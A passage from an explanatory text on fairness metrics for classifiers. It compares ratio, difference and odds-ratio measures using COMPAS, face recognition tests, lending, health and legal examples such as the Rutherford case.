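| Positive predictive value | 90% | 90% |
| Negative predictive value | 90% | 90% |

The false positive rate ratio is 0.526/0.011, or about 48. The identity gives the same result. Because the predictive values are equal, the false positive rate ratio is the ratio of the base-rate odds, (91/19)/(19/91) ≈ 22.9, times the ratio of the true positive rates, (90/91)/(9/19) ≈ 2.09, which is 47.9.

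Yet the court applied one rule to everybody, and a professional was treated the same in either group. The rates differ because the mix of people who don't reoffend differs between the groups. In the mostly professional group, 10 of the 19 people who don't reoffend are professionals who happened to stop, compared with only 1 of 91 in the other group.

Equalising the false positive rates would require treating similar thieves differently. One way is to flag only about 2 of the 100 professionals in the mostly professional group while flagging all 10 professionals in the mostly amateur group. Another is to flag about 52 of the 100 amateurs in the mostly amateur group, each with a 10% chance of reoffending, while flagging no amateurs in the mostly professional group.

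The ratio of 48 still reflects a real difference, because the rule needlessly burdens 10 people in one group and 1 in the other. If being flagged means detention, the families and neighbours of the mostly professional group lose ten times as many people who would have done no harm.

### Long's case against equal false positive rates

The philosopher Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. On Long's account, a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of the people who bear the risk of error, and it does this through the cut-off for a decision. Let TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the value of each outcome, such as a needless detention (FP) or the release of someone who reoffends (FN). If the aim is the best expected result, detention is right when the probability of reoffending is above

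(TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

If correct decisions have value 0, a needless detention −3 and a wrong release −1, the cut-off is 3/4. Long does not insist on this formula, since it leaves out rights, for example, but holds that the cut-off should depend on how bad the errors are. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities. If it does, the court may have to use a higher cut-off for Black defendants.

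Fairness also requires calibration: a given score should correspond to the same frequency of the outcome in every group. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of re-arrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and judges detained everyone who scored 8 or above. Among defendants with a score of 8, 40% of Black defendants would be detained needlessly, compared with 20% of white defendants. Judges would in effect be applying a lower cut-off to Black defendants without justification.

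Equal false positive rates require cut-offs that depend on the groups' base rates. Long tests this requirement with a grading example. Section 1 of a course has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in Section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. The false positive rates, meaning the shares of A papers that get a B, are 2/20 = 10% and 4/10 = 40%. Filbert, a Section 2 student who deserved an A but got a B, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, since the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. On Long's view, someone with no reason to prefer the other group has no complaint on behalf of his own, so the inequality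 alone is not unfair.

Long also considers a hypothetical county that uses COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of re-arrest. Equalising the false positive rates would mean raising the score threshold for Black applicants, so some would get nothing while white applicants at the same risk got the money.

A defender of equal false positive rates can answer that people who will not be re-arrested should have the same chance of going free, whatever their race. Long responds that this intuition comes from cases where we know the relevant facts about each person. If 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip and 30 must stay behind, a fair lottery gives each a 20% chance of exclusion (Long prints 25%), and men and women should face the same odds. A court does not know which defendants will not be re-arrested, so it cannot hold a lottery among them.

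The conclusion that Filbert has no reason to prefer Section 1 depends on Long's stipulation that the teacher grades the same way in both sections. Suppose instead that all the A papers are equally good, but the teacher distrusts Section 2 and marks down 40% of its A papers and only 10% of those in Section 1. The counts can be the same as before, with 80% of Bs correct in each section, yet Filbert's complaint is now sound. Neither equal predictive values nor unequal false positive rates show whether a procedure is fair, because that depends on whether similar people got similar treatment.

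Long also overstates the arithmetic in writing that a calibrated score with one cut-off must give the higher false positive rate to the group with the higher base rate. Suppose that a score identifies exactly which 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend. In group B it gives 50 people a 60% risk and 50 people a 20% risk, and both figures are accurate. Group B's base rate is therefore 40%, lower than group A's 50%. With a cut-off of 50%, nobody in group A is a false positive, but 20 of the 60 people in group B who will not reoffend are. Members of group B could reasonably object that the score is much less informative about them, a problem that the false positive rates reveal but a calibration check would miss. Long does accept that a calibrated tool can be unfair if it is needlessly inaccurate, or if somebody chose it to disadvantage a group.

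Long argues that false positive rates can also matter indirectly. A high rate can damage a whole community, which makes each further error worse and may justify a higher cut-off. Unequal rates can also be a sign of miscalibration, and other people may draw harmful conclusions from them. Long suspects that the Broward County scores are miscalibrated because they predict arrests, while judges want to know about crime.

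The argument, supported by the thieves example, shows that unequal false positive rates are not always unfair. But in the abstract, Long makes the stronger claim that equality of these rates "does not track anything about fairness", which is hard to reconcile with those concessions.

### Error ratios in face recognition

Differences in base rates cannot explain unequal error rates in face recognition tests, because the testers decide who is in the database. In a face search, software compares a photo of an unknown person with stored photos and returns those whose similarity score is above a threshold. The false positive identification rate is how often a search returns somebody when the person searched for is not in the database. The equivalent for checks that compare only two photos is the false match rate, which NIST, the US standards institute, measures on pairs of different people of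 the same sex, age and ethnicity.

NIST's 2019 study found large differences between groups. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that searches of 1.6 million US police photos produced more false positives for Black women, but that some algorithms did not show this difference and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, 10 times the rate for white men, but the Security Industry Association stresses in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that both rates are very low.

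With many groups, the ratio can be defined in several ways. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running comparison of algorithms, divides the worst group's error rate by three different denominators: the best group's rate, the arithmetic mean of all groups' rates, and their geometric mean. A ratio of 1 means parity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST preferred the geometric mean but found no measure fully satisfactory. One difficulty is that an algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low rate for another can look worse than an algorithm that is less accurate for both.

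The British tests published in December 2025 illustrate the difficulty. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. Police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets and extras from acting agencies. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, roughly 30,000 from each of the six combinations of sex and ethnic group. The volunteer was in the test database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

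Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The false positives depended on the threshold:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, white | Black over white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 9.9 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 138 |
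| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | not computable |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not computable |

As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the false positive rate for Black volunteers falls from 51.0% to 5.5%, while the ratio rises from 4.4 to 138. NIST's other summaries change less. The highest rate divided by the arithmetic mean of the three groups' rates rises from 1.4 to 1.7, and the highest rate divided by their geometric mean rises from 1.7 to 5.7. The white rate of 0.04% at the higher threshold corresponds to about one false positive in roughly 1,600 searches, so a second would have halved the ratio of 138. The difference in rates is still statistically significant.

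At a threshold of 0.80, the average false positive rate for Black volunteers combines 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, a ratio of about 25. At 0.90, there were no false positives, and the software found the right person in 86.9% of searches for Black volunteers and 91.3% for white volunteers. The Black-to-white ratio is 0.95 for successes and 13.1/8.7 = 1.5 for misses.

A defence based on predictive value, like Northpointe's, would not work here. If half of the searches in each group are for someone in the database, a candidate returned at a threshold of 0.70 would be the right person about 90% of the time for white subjects and 66% for Black subjects. Because the base rates are equal and the true positive rates nearly equal, the odds that a result is correct differ between the groups by about the same factor as the false positive rates.

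These rates group searches by the person in the photo, but a false match harms the stranger in the database whose picture comes up, who usually belongs to the same demographic group. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted who came up first in false matches. At 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of these people were Black women and 4% were white men, although the database held about as many photos of each. If the searches followed the pattern of arrests, in which Black women are about 1% and white men 69%, Black women would be 9% of the false matches and white men 29%. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) makes the general point that searching for a group more often produces more false positives for that group, apart from any difference in error rates.

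National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports tests of a replacement on the same photos. Between thresholds of 3052 and 3981, on that software's own scale, it found the right person every time and made no false matches, so there was no ratio to compute. At a lower threshold, where the overall false positive rate was 2%, the rates were 2.4% for Black and 1.5% for white volunteers, a ratio of 1.6. The older software's ratio was 138 at a similar overall rate of 2.7%, so most of the gap came from the software and not from the volunteers or their photos. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec had released the older version in 2020 and updated it several times since.

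The software's perfect scores on these photos may not carry over to police use, because the volunteers' photos were generally good and police often search with images from CCTV or doorbell cameras. The laboratory notes that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality. The laboratory's standard of fairness is also lenient, because it accepts any gap that is not statistically significant. When the overall false positive rate was 5%, the new software's rate was 6.6% for Black volunteers and 3.5% for white volunteers, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). A test on 401 people can easily miss a real difference of this size.

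The choice of threshold also had a downside for the police. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office says that trained staff check every match and that no decision depends on the software alone. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know this, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

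## Favourable and harmful outcomes

A match in a police face search is bad for the person matched, but in other settings a match can be good. *Through the Fairness Lens* (Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues, 2023) examines software that decides whether two records describe the same person, and gives two example uses. An airline compares passengers with a no-fly list, where a match can keep someone off the plane. A business compares its customers with a list of big spenders and sends exclusive offers to those who match. If the software matches one group half as often as another, that group is better off at the airport and worse off with the business.

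A group with a selection-rate ratio below 1 is disadvantaged when the predicted class is a benefit and advantaged when it is a burden. The ratio of 1.69 for Black defendants in Broward County counts against COMPAS because a flag could lead to detention. If the county had used the flags to hand out job training, the same ratio would have been an advantage for them.

For a burden, the four-fifths threshold also inverts, so the equivalent of a ratio below 0.8 is a ratio above 1/0.8 = 1.25. The comparison group changes as well. The Uniform Guidelines divide by the highest selection rate because the group hired most often is the best off, but with a burden the best-off group has the lowest rate. Suppose an auditor applied New York's hiring formula unchanged to the COMPAS flags. The highest rate is the Black rate, 0.588, so Black defendants would get a ratio of 1 and white defendants 0.59. Using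 the 0.8 threshold, the auditor would conclude that COMPAS was biased against white defendants.

Watkins and Chen point out that the usual metric requires someone to decide which outcome is good, and that this can be harder than it looks. A job offer may be for exploitative work, and a court may grant bail to a defendant who cannot afford to pay it.

### A ratio and the ratio of its complement

An analyst can also compute the ratio for the opposite outcome of the same decisions, such as rejections instead of approvals, or people left alone instead of people flagged. The two ratios can give very different impressions.

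| | Group A | Group B | A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lender, approvals | 96% | 98% | 0.98 |
| First lender, rejections | 4% | 2% | 2.00 |
| Second lender, approvals | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Second lender, rejections | 80% | 70% | 1.14 |

The first lender's approval rates are close to equal, but it rejects group A twice as often as the other group. The second lender's approval rates fail the four-fifths test badly, but the ratio of its rejection rates is within the limit of 1.25.

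The approval and rejection ratios always agree about which group did better. They disagree about the size of the gap because they divide the same number of percentage points by different rates. The first lender's gap is 2 points, which is tiny next to an approval rate of 98% and as large as the whole rejection rate of 2%. If *b* is the approval rate of the comparison group, then

rejection ratio − 1 = (1 − approval ratio) × *b*/(1 − *b*)

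The last term is the comparison group's odds of approval. At the first lender the odds are 98 to 2, or 49, so an approval ratio 0.0204 below 1 corresponds to a rejection ratio 1.00 above 1. At the second lender the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, so an approval ratio 0.333 below 1 corresponds to a rejection ratio only 0.143 above 1.

Testing the approval ratio against 0.8 can give a different result from testing the rejection ratio against 1.25. The two tests are equivalent only if the comparison group's approval rate is 5/9, about 56%, in which case a group approved at 4/9 is exactly on both limits. The rejection test is stricter when the comparison group's approval rate is above 5/9, and the approval test is stricter when it is below. At some approval rates, a lender cannot fail one of the tests. If the comparison group's approval rate is 20% or less, its rejection rate is at least 80%, so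 the rejection ratio cannot exceed 1.25 even if the lender rejects everyone in the worse-off group. If the worse-off group's approval rate is 80% or more, the approval ratio cannot fall below 0.8.

Watkins and Chen note that swapping the outcomes changes the metric, but their formula for the new value is wrong. They give the reciprocal of the original ratio, which is the result of swapping the groups instead. In the 1979 hiring example, the reciprocal is 2, while the ratio of rejection rates is 1.75.

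### How the cut-off moves both ratios

Many classifiers select everybody whose score is above a cut-off, and moving the cut-off changes both ratios even if the scores stay the same. For example, two groups' scores might follow normal distributions with the same spread and averages half a standard deviation apart.

| Higher group passes | Lower group passes | Ratio of pass rates | Ratio of fail rates |
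|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.6% | 0.98 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 87.4% | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 63.4% | 0.79 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 9.0% | 0.45 | 1.14 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.32 | 1.04 |

In the second row, 95% of the higher group pass, so the cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations below that group's average. It is then 1.145 below the lower group's average, and 87.4% of a normal distribution is above that point. The pass ratio is 87.4/95 = 0.92 and the fail ratio is 12.6/5 = 2.5.

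As the cut-off rises, the pass ratio moves away from 1 and the fail ratio moves towards it. The pass ratio is below 0.8 when fewer than about 81% of the higher group pass, and the fail ratio is above 1.25 when more than about 35% of that group pass. Both ratios show a disparity between those two pass rates, and only one does outside them. Two employers using the same scores could therefore get opposite results from the same ratio if one sets a low cut-off and the other a very high one.

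### Scanlan's claim about rare outcomes

James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer who specialises in the use of statistics in litigation, has argued since 1987 that this pattern is general. Scanlan (2014) writes in *Race and Mortality Revisited* that the rarer an outcome is, the larger the relative difference tends to be between two groups' rates of experiencing it, and the smaller the relative difference between their rates of avoiding it.

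For example, 24.7% of Black Americans and 10.8% of white Americans were below the poverty line in 2004, a ratio of 2.29. The shares below three-quarters of the poverty line were 17.8% and 7.2%, a ratio of 2.48. If a government lifted everybody between these two levels out of poverty, the poverty ratio would rise to 2.48, although nobody had become poorer, while the white-to-Black ratio for avoiding poverty would fall from 1.18 to 1.13.

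Whether a disparity appears to grow or shrink over time can depend on which outcome is compared. Between 1990 and 1998 the share of women over 40 who had mammograms rose from 52.7% to 68.0% among white women and from 45.2% to 60.2% among Hispanic women. The white-to-Hispanic ratio for having a mammogram fell from 1.17 to 1.13, which indicates a shrinking disparity, but the Hispanic-to-white ratio for not having one rose from 1.16 to 1.24, which indicates a growing one. The National Center for Health Statistics, a US government agency, recognised this problem in 2005 and recommended measuring all health disparities by the adverse outcome. Scanlan regards that as an arbitrary choice between two flawed measures, since the same forces keep some women from screening whichever outcome is counted.

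In Amstat News' *Misunderstanding of Statistics Leads to Misguided Law Enforcement Policies*, Scanlan applies the argument to regulators. In 1994 federal agencies warned mortgage lenders that they could be liable for unnecessarily strict criteria that disqualified minority applicants more often. Relaxing the criteria tends to bring the ratio of approval rates closer to 1 and move the ratio of rejection rates further from 1. The regulators kept comparing rejections, so a lender that did what they asked could look more discriminatory than one that ignored them. American Banker's *Regulators need schooling on measuring lending bias* compares two lenders. One approves 80% of an advantaged group and 63% of a disadvantaged group, and the other approves 95% and 87%. The first lender looks more discriminatory by the ratio of approval rates (0.79 against 0.92), which is the usual comparison in employment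 cases. The second looks more discriminatory by the ratio of rejection rates (2.6 against 1.85), which is the usual comparison in lending cases.

School discipline is another of Scanlan's examples, and Schield, in *Statistical Literacy*, found a case that fits. Schools in St Paul, Minnesota, gave teachers training on racial equity, narrowed the kinds of behaviour that led to suspension and told principals to keep pupils in class where possible. Suspensions fell by 37% for Black pupils and by 44% for white pupils, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 6.2 to 7.6. (The two percentages would give only about 7.0, so one of the printed figures must be off, but the ratio rises either way.)

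Schield's analysis also shows when the pattern does not hold. The ratio for a shrinking outcome rises if the rate falls by a larger percentage in the group that started with the lower rate. The opposite ratio then usually moves closer to 1, but not always. Suppose a lender's rejection rate falls from 20% to 2% for one group and from 40% to 36% for the other. The rejection ratio rises from 2 to 18, and the approval ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.65. Both ratios move further from 1, and the gap between the groups' rates widens from 20 to 34 percentage points.

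Scanlan offers little proof beyond examples and normal curves. Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017), in *Risk ratios and Scanlan’s HRX*, showed that both halves of the claim hold at every cut-off if one ratio falls steadily as scores rise. This ratio is the share of the lower-scoring group with a given score divided by the share of the higher-scoring group with that score.

The fail ratio is the average of these quotients over all scores below the cut-off, and the pass ratio is their average over all scores above it, both weighted by the higher group's numbers. Lowering the cut-off moves the smallest quotients in the fail average into the pass average, where they are larger than any already there. Both ratios therefore rise, the pass ratio towards 1.

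Two normal distributions meet the condition if their spreads are equal, but even a small difference in spread breaks it. In one of the paper's examples, the higher group has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lower group has 0.4 and 1.1. With a cut-off at 0.5, where half of the higher group passes, the pass ratio is 0.93. At 1.5, where 16% pass, it is exactly 1, and beyond that the lower group passes more often. The relative gap therefore narrows and then reverses as passing becomes rarer, which is the opposite of Scanlan's claim. Thomas and Hettmansperger conclude that the pattern is "not a robust condition", though it often holds over the range of scores that matters in practice. For example, it holds between 400 and 700 points on American college admission tests, where the averages of Black and white test-takers were about 100 points apart and the spreads were similar.

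*Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) compared the poorest and richest 40% of households in 43 low- and middle-income countries. There too, ratios of child mortality tended to be higher where mortality was lower, but the scatter was wide. Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, for example, had comparatively low mortality but ratios of only 1.15 and 1.01. Countries' rankings by the ratio for having skilled help at birth and by the ratio for lacking it were negatively correlated (−0.47), but the equivalent rankings for immunisation were positively correlated (0.40).

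Scanlan's warning is useful to anyone comparing two classifiers, two cut-offs or two years, because a difference in overall selection rates may by itself change the ratio. The argument is weaker as a defence against a charge of discrimination. If the two score distributions were identical, every ratio in the table above would be 1 at every cut-off, so the cut-off can only enlarge or shrink a gap already in the scores. Thomas and Hettmansperger write that the statistical pattern, rather than discrimination, may be the reason for a disparity, but the pattern does not explain why the scores differ.

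Scanlan proposes estimating that underlying gap by working out how many standard deviations apart two normal distributions would have to be to produce the observed rates. This gives 0.5 for every row of the table. For the mammograms, the estimate barely changes, from 0.19 to 0.21. Schield objects that there is no reason to assume the real distributions are normal, and Scanlan admits that the method has limits.

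### Punitive and assistive interventions

Another approach is to choose what to compare based on the classifier's purpose. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, distinguishes punitive from assistive interventions. Denying bail is punitive, so an auditor should look at false positives, the people selected by mistake. For an assistive intervention such as a food subsidy, the people wronged are those who need it and don't get it, so the auditor should look at false negatives. The chapter arranges these choices in a "Fairness Tree", a diagram meant to help officials and data scientists choose a metric.

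Even when an intervention is punitive, its false positives can be divided by different groups of people, and the resulting rates can conflict. Rodolfa and colleagues give an extreme example. Group A has 1,000 people, of whom a court jails 100, 10 of them wrongly. Group B has 3,000 people, of whom it jails 300, 30 of them wrongly. In both groups, 1% of all members are wrongly in jail, and 10% of the prisoners are innocent. But suppose the other 900 people in group A are all guilty and the other 2,700 in group B are all innocent. Then the court has jailed every innocent person in group A (10 of 10) but only 1.1% of those in group B (30 of 2,730). ProPublica and Northpointe also divided false positives by different groups of people, so knowing that an intervention is punitive does not settle their dispute.

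For assistive programmes, too, the ratio between groups can depend heavily on whether it compares a rate or its complement. Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two groups need help, and a small programme reaches 60 of them in one group and 30 in the other. The false negative rates are 94% and 97%, a ratio of 0.97. The true positive rates are 6% and 3%, a ratio of 2. With so few places, the false negative rates of both groups must be close to 1, so their ratio is also close to 1. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio of true positive rates for programmes that can serve only a fraction of the people in need, though both ratios describe the same people and the same decisions.

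Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, compared true positive rates between groups by ratio in four real problems. In one, Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to people at risk of returning to jail and had room for 500 people over four months. The models predicted jail bookings, much as COMPAS predicts arrests, but here a high score led to an offer of help. Without correction, the models' true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white than for Black people in need. The researchers then chose a separate cut-off for each group, which brought the ratio close to 1 and made no measurable difference to how many of the 500 selections were correct.

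One case in the same study does not fit the two categories well. San Jose, in California, cannot inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings every year, so the researchers built a model to predict where inspectors would find serious safety violations. They treated inspection as assistance and compared neighbourhoods by income. That makes sense for the tenants, but for a landlord an inspection is more like an accusation, and a landlord with a safe building would want to know the false positive rate. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani accept that in many programmes both types of error do harm. In principle one could estimate the harm from each type and add them up, but they think good estimates are usually unavailable, and they advise showing officials several options instead.

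### A fraud inquiry that can end in a payment

Welfare fraud models are the hardest case for distinguishing favourable from harmful outcomes, because an investigation may find that the claimant was underpaid. In this invented example, a benefits office investigates the claims its model flags from two groups of 1,000 claimants each.

| | Group A | Group B | A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 200 | 100 | 2.00 |
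| Not investigated | 800 | 900 | 0.89 |
| Had received too much | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |
| Had received too little | 50 | 10 | 5.00 |
| Had received the right amount | 100 | 50 | 2.00 |

If the office treats an inquiry as a burden, group A faces one twice as often as the other group. If it instead compares the shares of people left alone, the ratio is 0.89, which appears to pass the four-fifths test. Most fraud models will appear to pass this way, because they flag few people and leave nearly everyone in both groups alone.

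The error rates depend on what the office codes as a positive label. If "positive" means that the claim was wrong in either direction, half of the inquiries in each group were justified and the ratio of positive predictive values is 1. If it means that the claimant had received too much, the positive predictive values are 25% and 40%, a ratio of 0.63, and the model looks much less accurate for group A. But under this second definition, the false positives in group A include 50 people who received more money as a result of the inquiry. It would be odd to count them as harmed by the model, even if the inquiry was unpleasant.

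The punitive and assistive labels become useful again if the office applies them to each result instead of the whole inquiry. The inquiry was punitive for the 100 and 50 people whom the office investigated needlessly, and they are its false positives. It was assistive for the underpaid claimants, so the relevant error is missing someone who was underpaid. The office cannot estimate how many it missed until it checks a random sample of the claims that the model did not flag. Without that check, the ratio of 5 could mean that the model is much better at finding underpayment in group A, or only that underpayment is much more common there.

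### Reporting both directions

Houweling and colleagues recommend describing an inequality in terms of both the outcome and its opposite, because each is informative. In Brazil the poorest women were over 20 times as likely as the richest to give birth without skilled help. The richest were only 1.38 times as likely to have skilled help, since most births in Brazil were attended. Both figures are needed to see that poor women make up nearly all of the unattended births and that most poor women were attended.

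Publishing the underlying rates works even better, since anyone can then calculate both ratios. But developers sometimes need a single number, for instance to use as a constraint while training a model. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, use a two-sided ratio that they credit to Menon and Williamson (2018). They divide each group's selection rate by that of the whole population, do the same with rejection rates, and take the smallest quotient. The result is the same whether selection is labelled a benefit or a burden.

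For the lender with approval rates of 96% and 98%, and two groups of equal size, the overall approval rate is 97%. The approval quotients are 0.99 and 1.01, the rejection quotients are 4/3 = 1.33 and 2/3 = 0.67, and the two-sided measure is 0.67. This is lower than the ordinary approval ratio of 0.98 because the two-sided measure also compares rejection rates.

However, dividing by the overall rate can hide a disparity that affects a small group. Suppose the group with the 98% approval rate makes up nine-tenths of the applicants. The overall rejection rate is then 2.2%. The small group's rejection quotient is 4/2.2 = 1.82, but the measure keeps only the smallest quotient, which is now the large group's 2/2.2 = 0.91. The lender passes a threshold of 0.8 although it still rejects the small group twice as often. Dividing the two groups' rates by each other and keeping the smaller quotient gives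 0.5 whatever the sizes of the groups. Some toolkits already report the smaller quotient, which removes the need to choose a comparison group, but they calculate it for only one outcome. For approvals, it would give this lender 0.98.

The stricter version can also be too strict. Approval rates of 99.8% and 99.9% give a ratio of 0.5, the same as approval rates of 30% and 60%. One extra rejection per 1,000 people may matter a great deal in a decision about detention and very little in one about a discount, and no formula based on rates alone can distinguish the two. Watkins and Chen raise a legal doubt about symmetrical ratios of any kind. A test that also flags cases where the usually advantaged group does worse involves the contested question of "reverse discrimination", and it is unclear what weight a court would give it.

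### The British courts and the Rutherford case

British judges have had to decide whether to compare the people a rule helps or the people it hurts. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Rutherford and others*, two men over 65 challenged a law that ended protection against unfair dismissal and the right to redundancy pay at that age. The two men argued that the law discriminated indirectly against men because more men than women worked past 65.

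The size of the effect depended on whether the comparison covered the people who lost their rights or those who kept them. About 98.8% of the workforce was under the age limit and kept its rights. Men were over-represented by a ratio of 1.44 among the people who lost them, but among those who kept them the shares of men and women differed by a factor of only about 1.004.

The Court of Appeal had already warned against relying on the disadvantaged alone. If 99.5% of men and 99% of women can meet a condition, it is true but misleading to stress that women fail at twice the rate of men (1% against 0.5%). In May 2006 the House of Lords, then the highest court, dismissed the men's appeal and preferred to compare the advantaged. According to one passage, some analysis of the disadvantaged may be appropriate in other cases, but it becomes harder to justify as the advantaged majority in both groups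 grows.

That reasoning makes it very difficult to challenge any rule that affects few people. If men had been half of the workforce and all of the 1.2% who lost their rights had been men, 97.6% of men would have kept their rights, against 100% of women, and the ratio would still have been 0.98. A fraud model that investigated 2% of one group and nobody in another would also have a ratio of 0.98. The result in Rutherford did not depend on this reasoning alone, since the judges also thought that 1.44 was too small to matter and that the law distinguished people by age and not by sex.

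According to Solicitors Journal's *Rutherford saga*, one of the judgments in the case favoured a compromise in which courts would usually consider both the advantaged and the disadvantaged as shares of everyone the rule covers. The judgment also rejected the men's argument that European law on the burden of proof forbade a comparison of the advantaged. Lord Walker, one of the five judges who heard the appeal in the House of Lords, still referred to "the mystery of the true principle of the decision" in a later lecture on discrimination law.

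## Ratio, difference and odds ratio

If the judges in the Rutherford case had subtracted one rate from the other instead of dividing, it would not have mattered whether they compared the people who lost their rights or those who kept them. Both comparisons would have given the same number apart from its sign. For a group with rate *a* and a comparison group with rate *b*, there are three common comparisons:

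ratio = *a* / *b*

difference = *a* − *b*

odds ratio = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)]

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% approval rate means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If two groups have equal rates, the ratio and the odds ratio are 1 and the difference is 0.

| Rates compared | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
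|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broward false positives (Black, white) | 44.8% | 23.5% | 1.91 | 0.214 | 2.65 |
| False positives, invented | 2% | 1% | 2.00 | 0.01 | 2.02 |
| True negatives, same people | 98% | 99% | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Approvals | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0.58 |
| Rejections, same people | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 0.10 | 1.71 |

### How a limit on the ratio limits the difference

Researchers who build fair classifiers mostly use differences. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications, of which 136 used the difference in selection rates and 60 used the ratio. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) asked five teams who had trained models with one of the two measures why they chose it. All five had used the difference because earlier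 work did.

Yeh and colleagues define both measures so that 0 means equality. If *M* is the larger rate and *m* the smaller,

difference gap = *M* − *m*

ratio gap = 1 − *m*/*M* = (*M* − *m*)/*M* = difference gap / *M*

The ratio gap is defined as 0 if both rates are 0. Since the larger rate, *M*, is at most 1, the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference gap. Keeping the ratio gap below 0.2 therefore also keeps the two rates within 20 percentage points of each other, and within 2 points if the larger rate is 10%.

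A limit on the difference gives no such protection. In the paper's example, a tool wrongly flags 2% of Black and 1% of white defendants who would not reoffend. The difference gap of 0.01 looks negligible, but the ratio gap is 0.5, because the tool makes this mistake twice as often with Black defendants. With rates of 1% and 0%, the difference gap is still 0.01 and the ratio gap is 1. (The paper states that a classifier within a tolerance *T* on the ratio is also within any smaller tolerance on the difference. This should be any larger one: rates of 80% and 100% have both gaps at 0.2 and fail a limit of 0.1.)

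The range of the rates determines how far the two measures can diverge. If every rate lies between *l* and *h* and the difference gap is *D*, the larger rate is at least *l* + *D* and at most *h*, so the ratio gap lies between *D*/*h* and *D*/(*l* + *D*). For a difference gap of 0.1, the ratio gap is between 0.11 and 0.15 if the rates lie between 0.55 and 0.95, and between 0.24 and 0.91 if they lie between 0.01 and 0.41.

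Yeh and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio gap by the midpoint of this range, and prove that the error is at most (1 − *l*/*h*)/2. An algebra mistake makes this bound much looser than necessary. The largest possible error is (1 − √(*l*/*h*))²/2, which is 0.06 rather than 0.29 for rates between 0.3 and 0.7. Rates well away from 0 can therefore be converted more accurately than the paper suggests.

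### Random models and trained models

Yeh and colleagues ran three experiments on two data sets. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, their own models predicted reoffending for Black and white defendants. In LIAR, a collection of statements labeled as lies or not, the groups were Democrats and Republicans. They compared the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy (the share of all predictions that are correct).

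To see which combinations of the two gaps can occur, the researchers randomly drew the weights of a logistic regression 1.5 million times. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of a person's attributes into a probability. The models' accuracy stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, and their two gaps fell almost on a straight line. The false positive and false negative rates ranged from 0 to 1, and models with the same difference could have very different ratios. When the researchers removed race or party, and the attributes that could stand in for it, the differences became much smaller but the ratio gaps still ranged from 0 to 1.

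Yeh and colleagues conclude that a model may satisfy a limit on the difference without any effort to make it fair, and that typical models almost never satisfy a reasonable limit on the ratio. The first point is sound, but the second needs other evidence, because theirs comes from models with random weights, most of which nobody would use.

They then trained models to be accurate and fair at once, by minimising

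(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × gap

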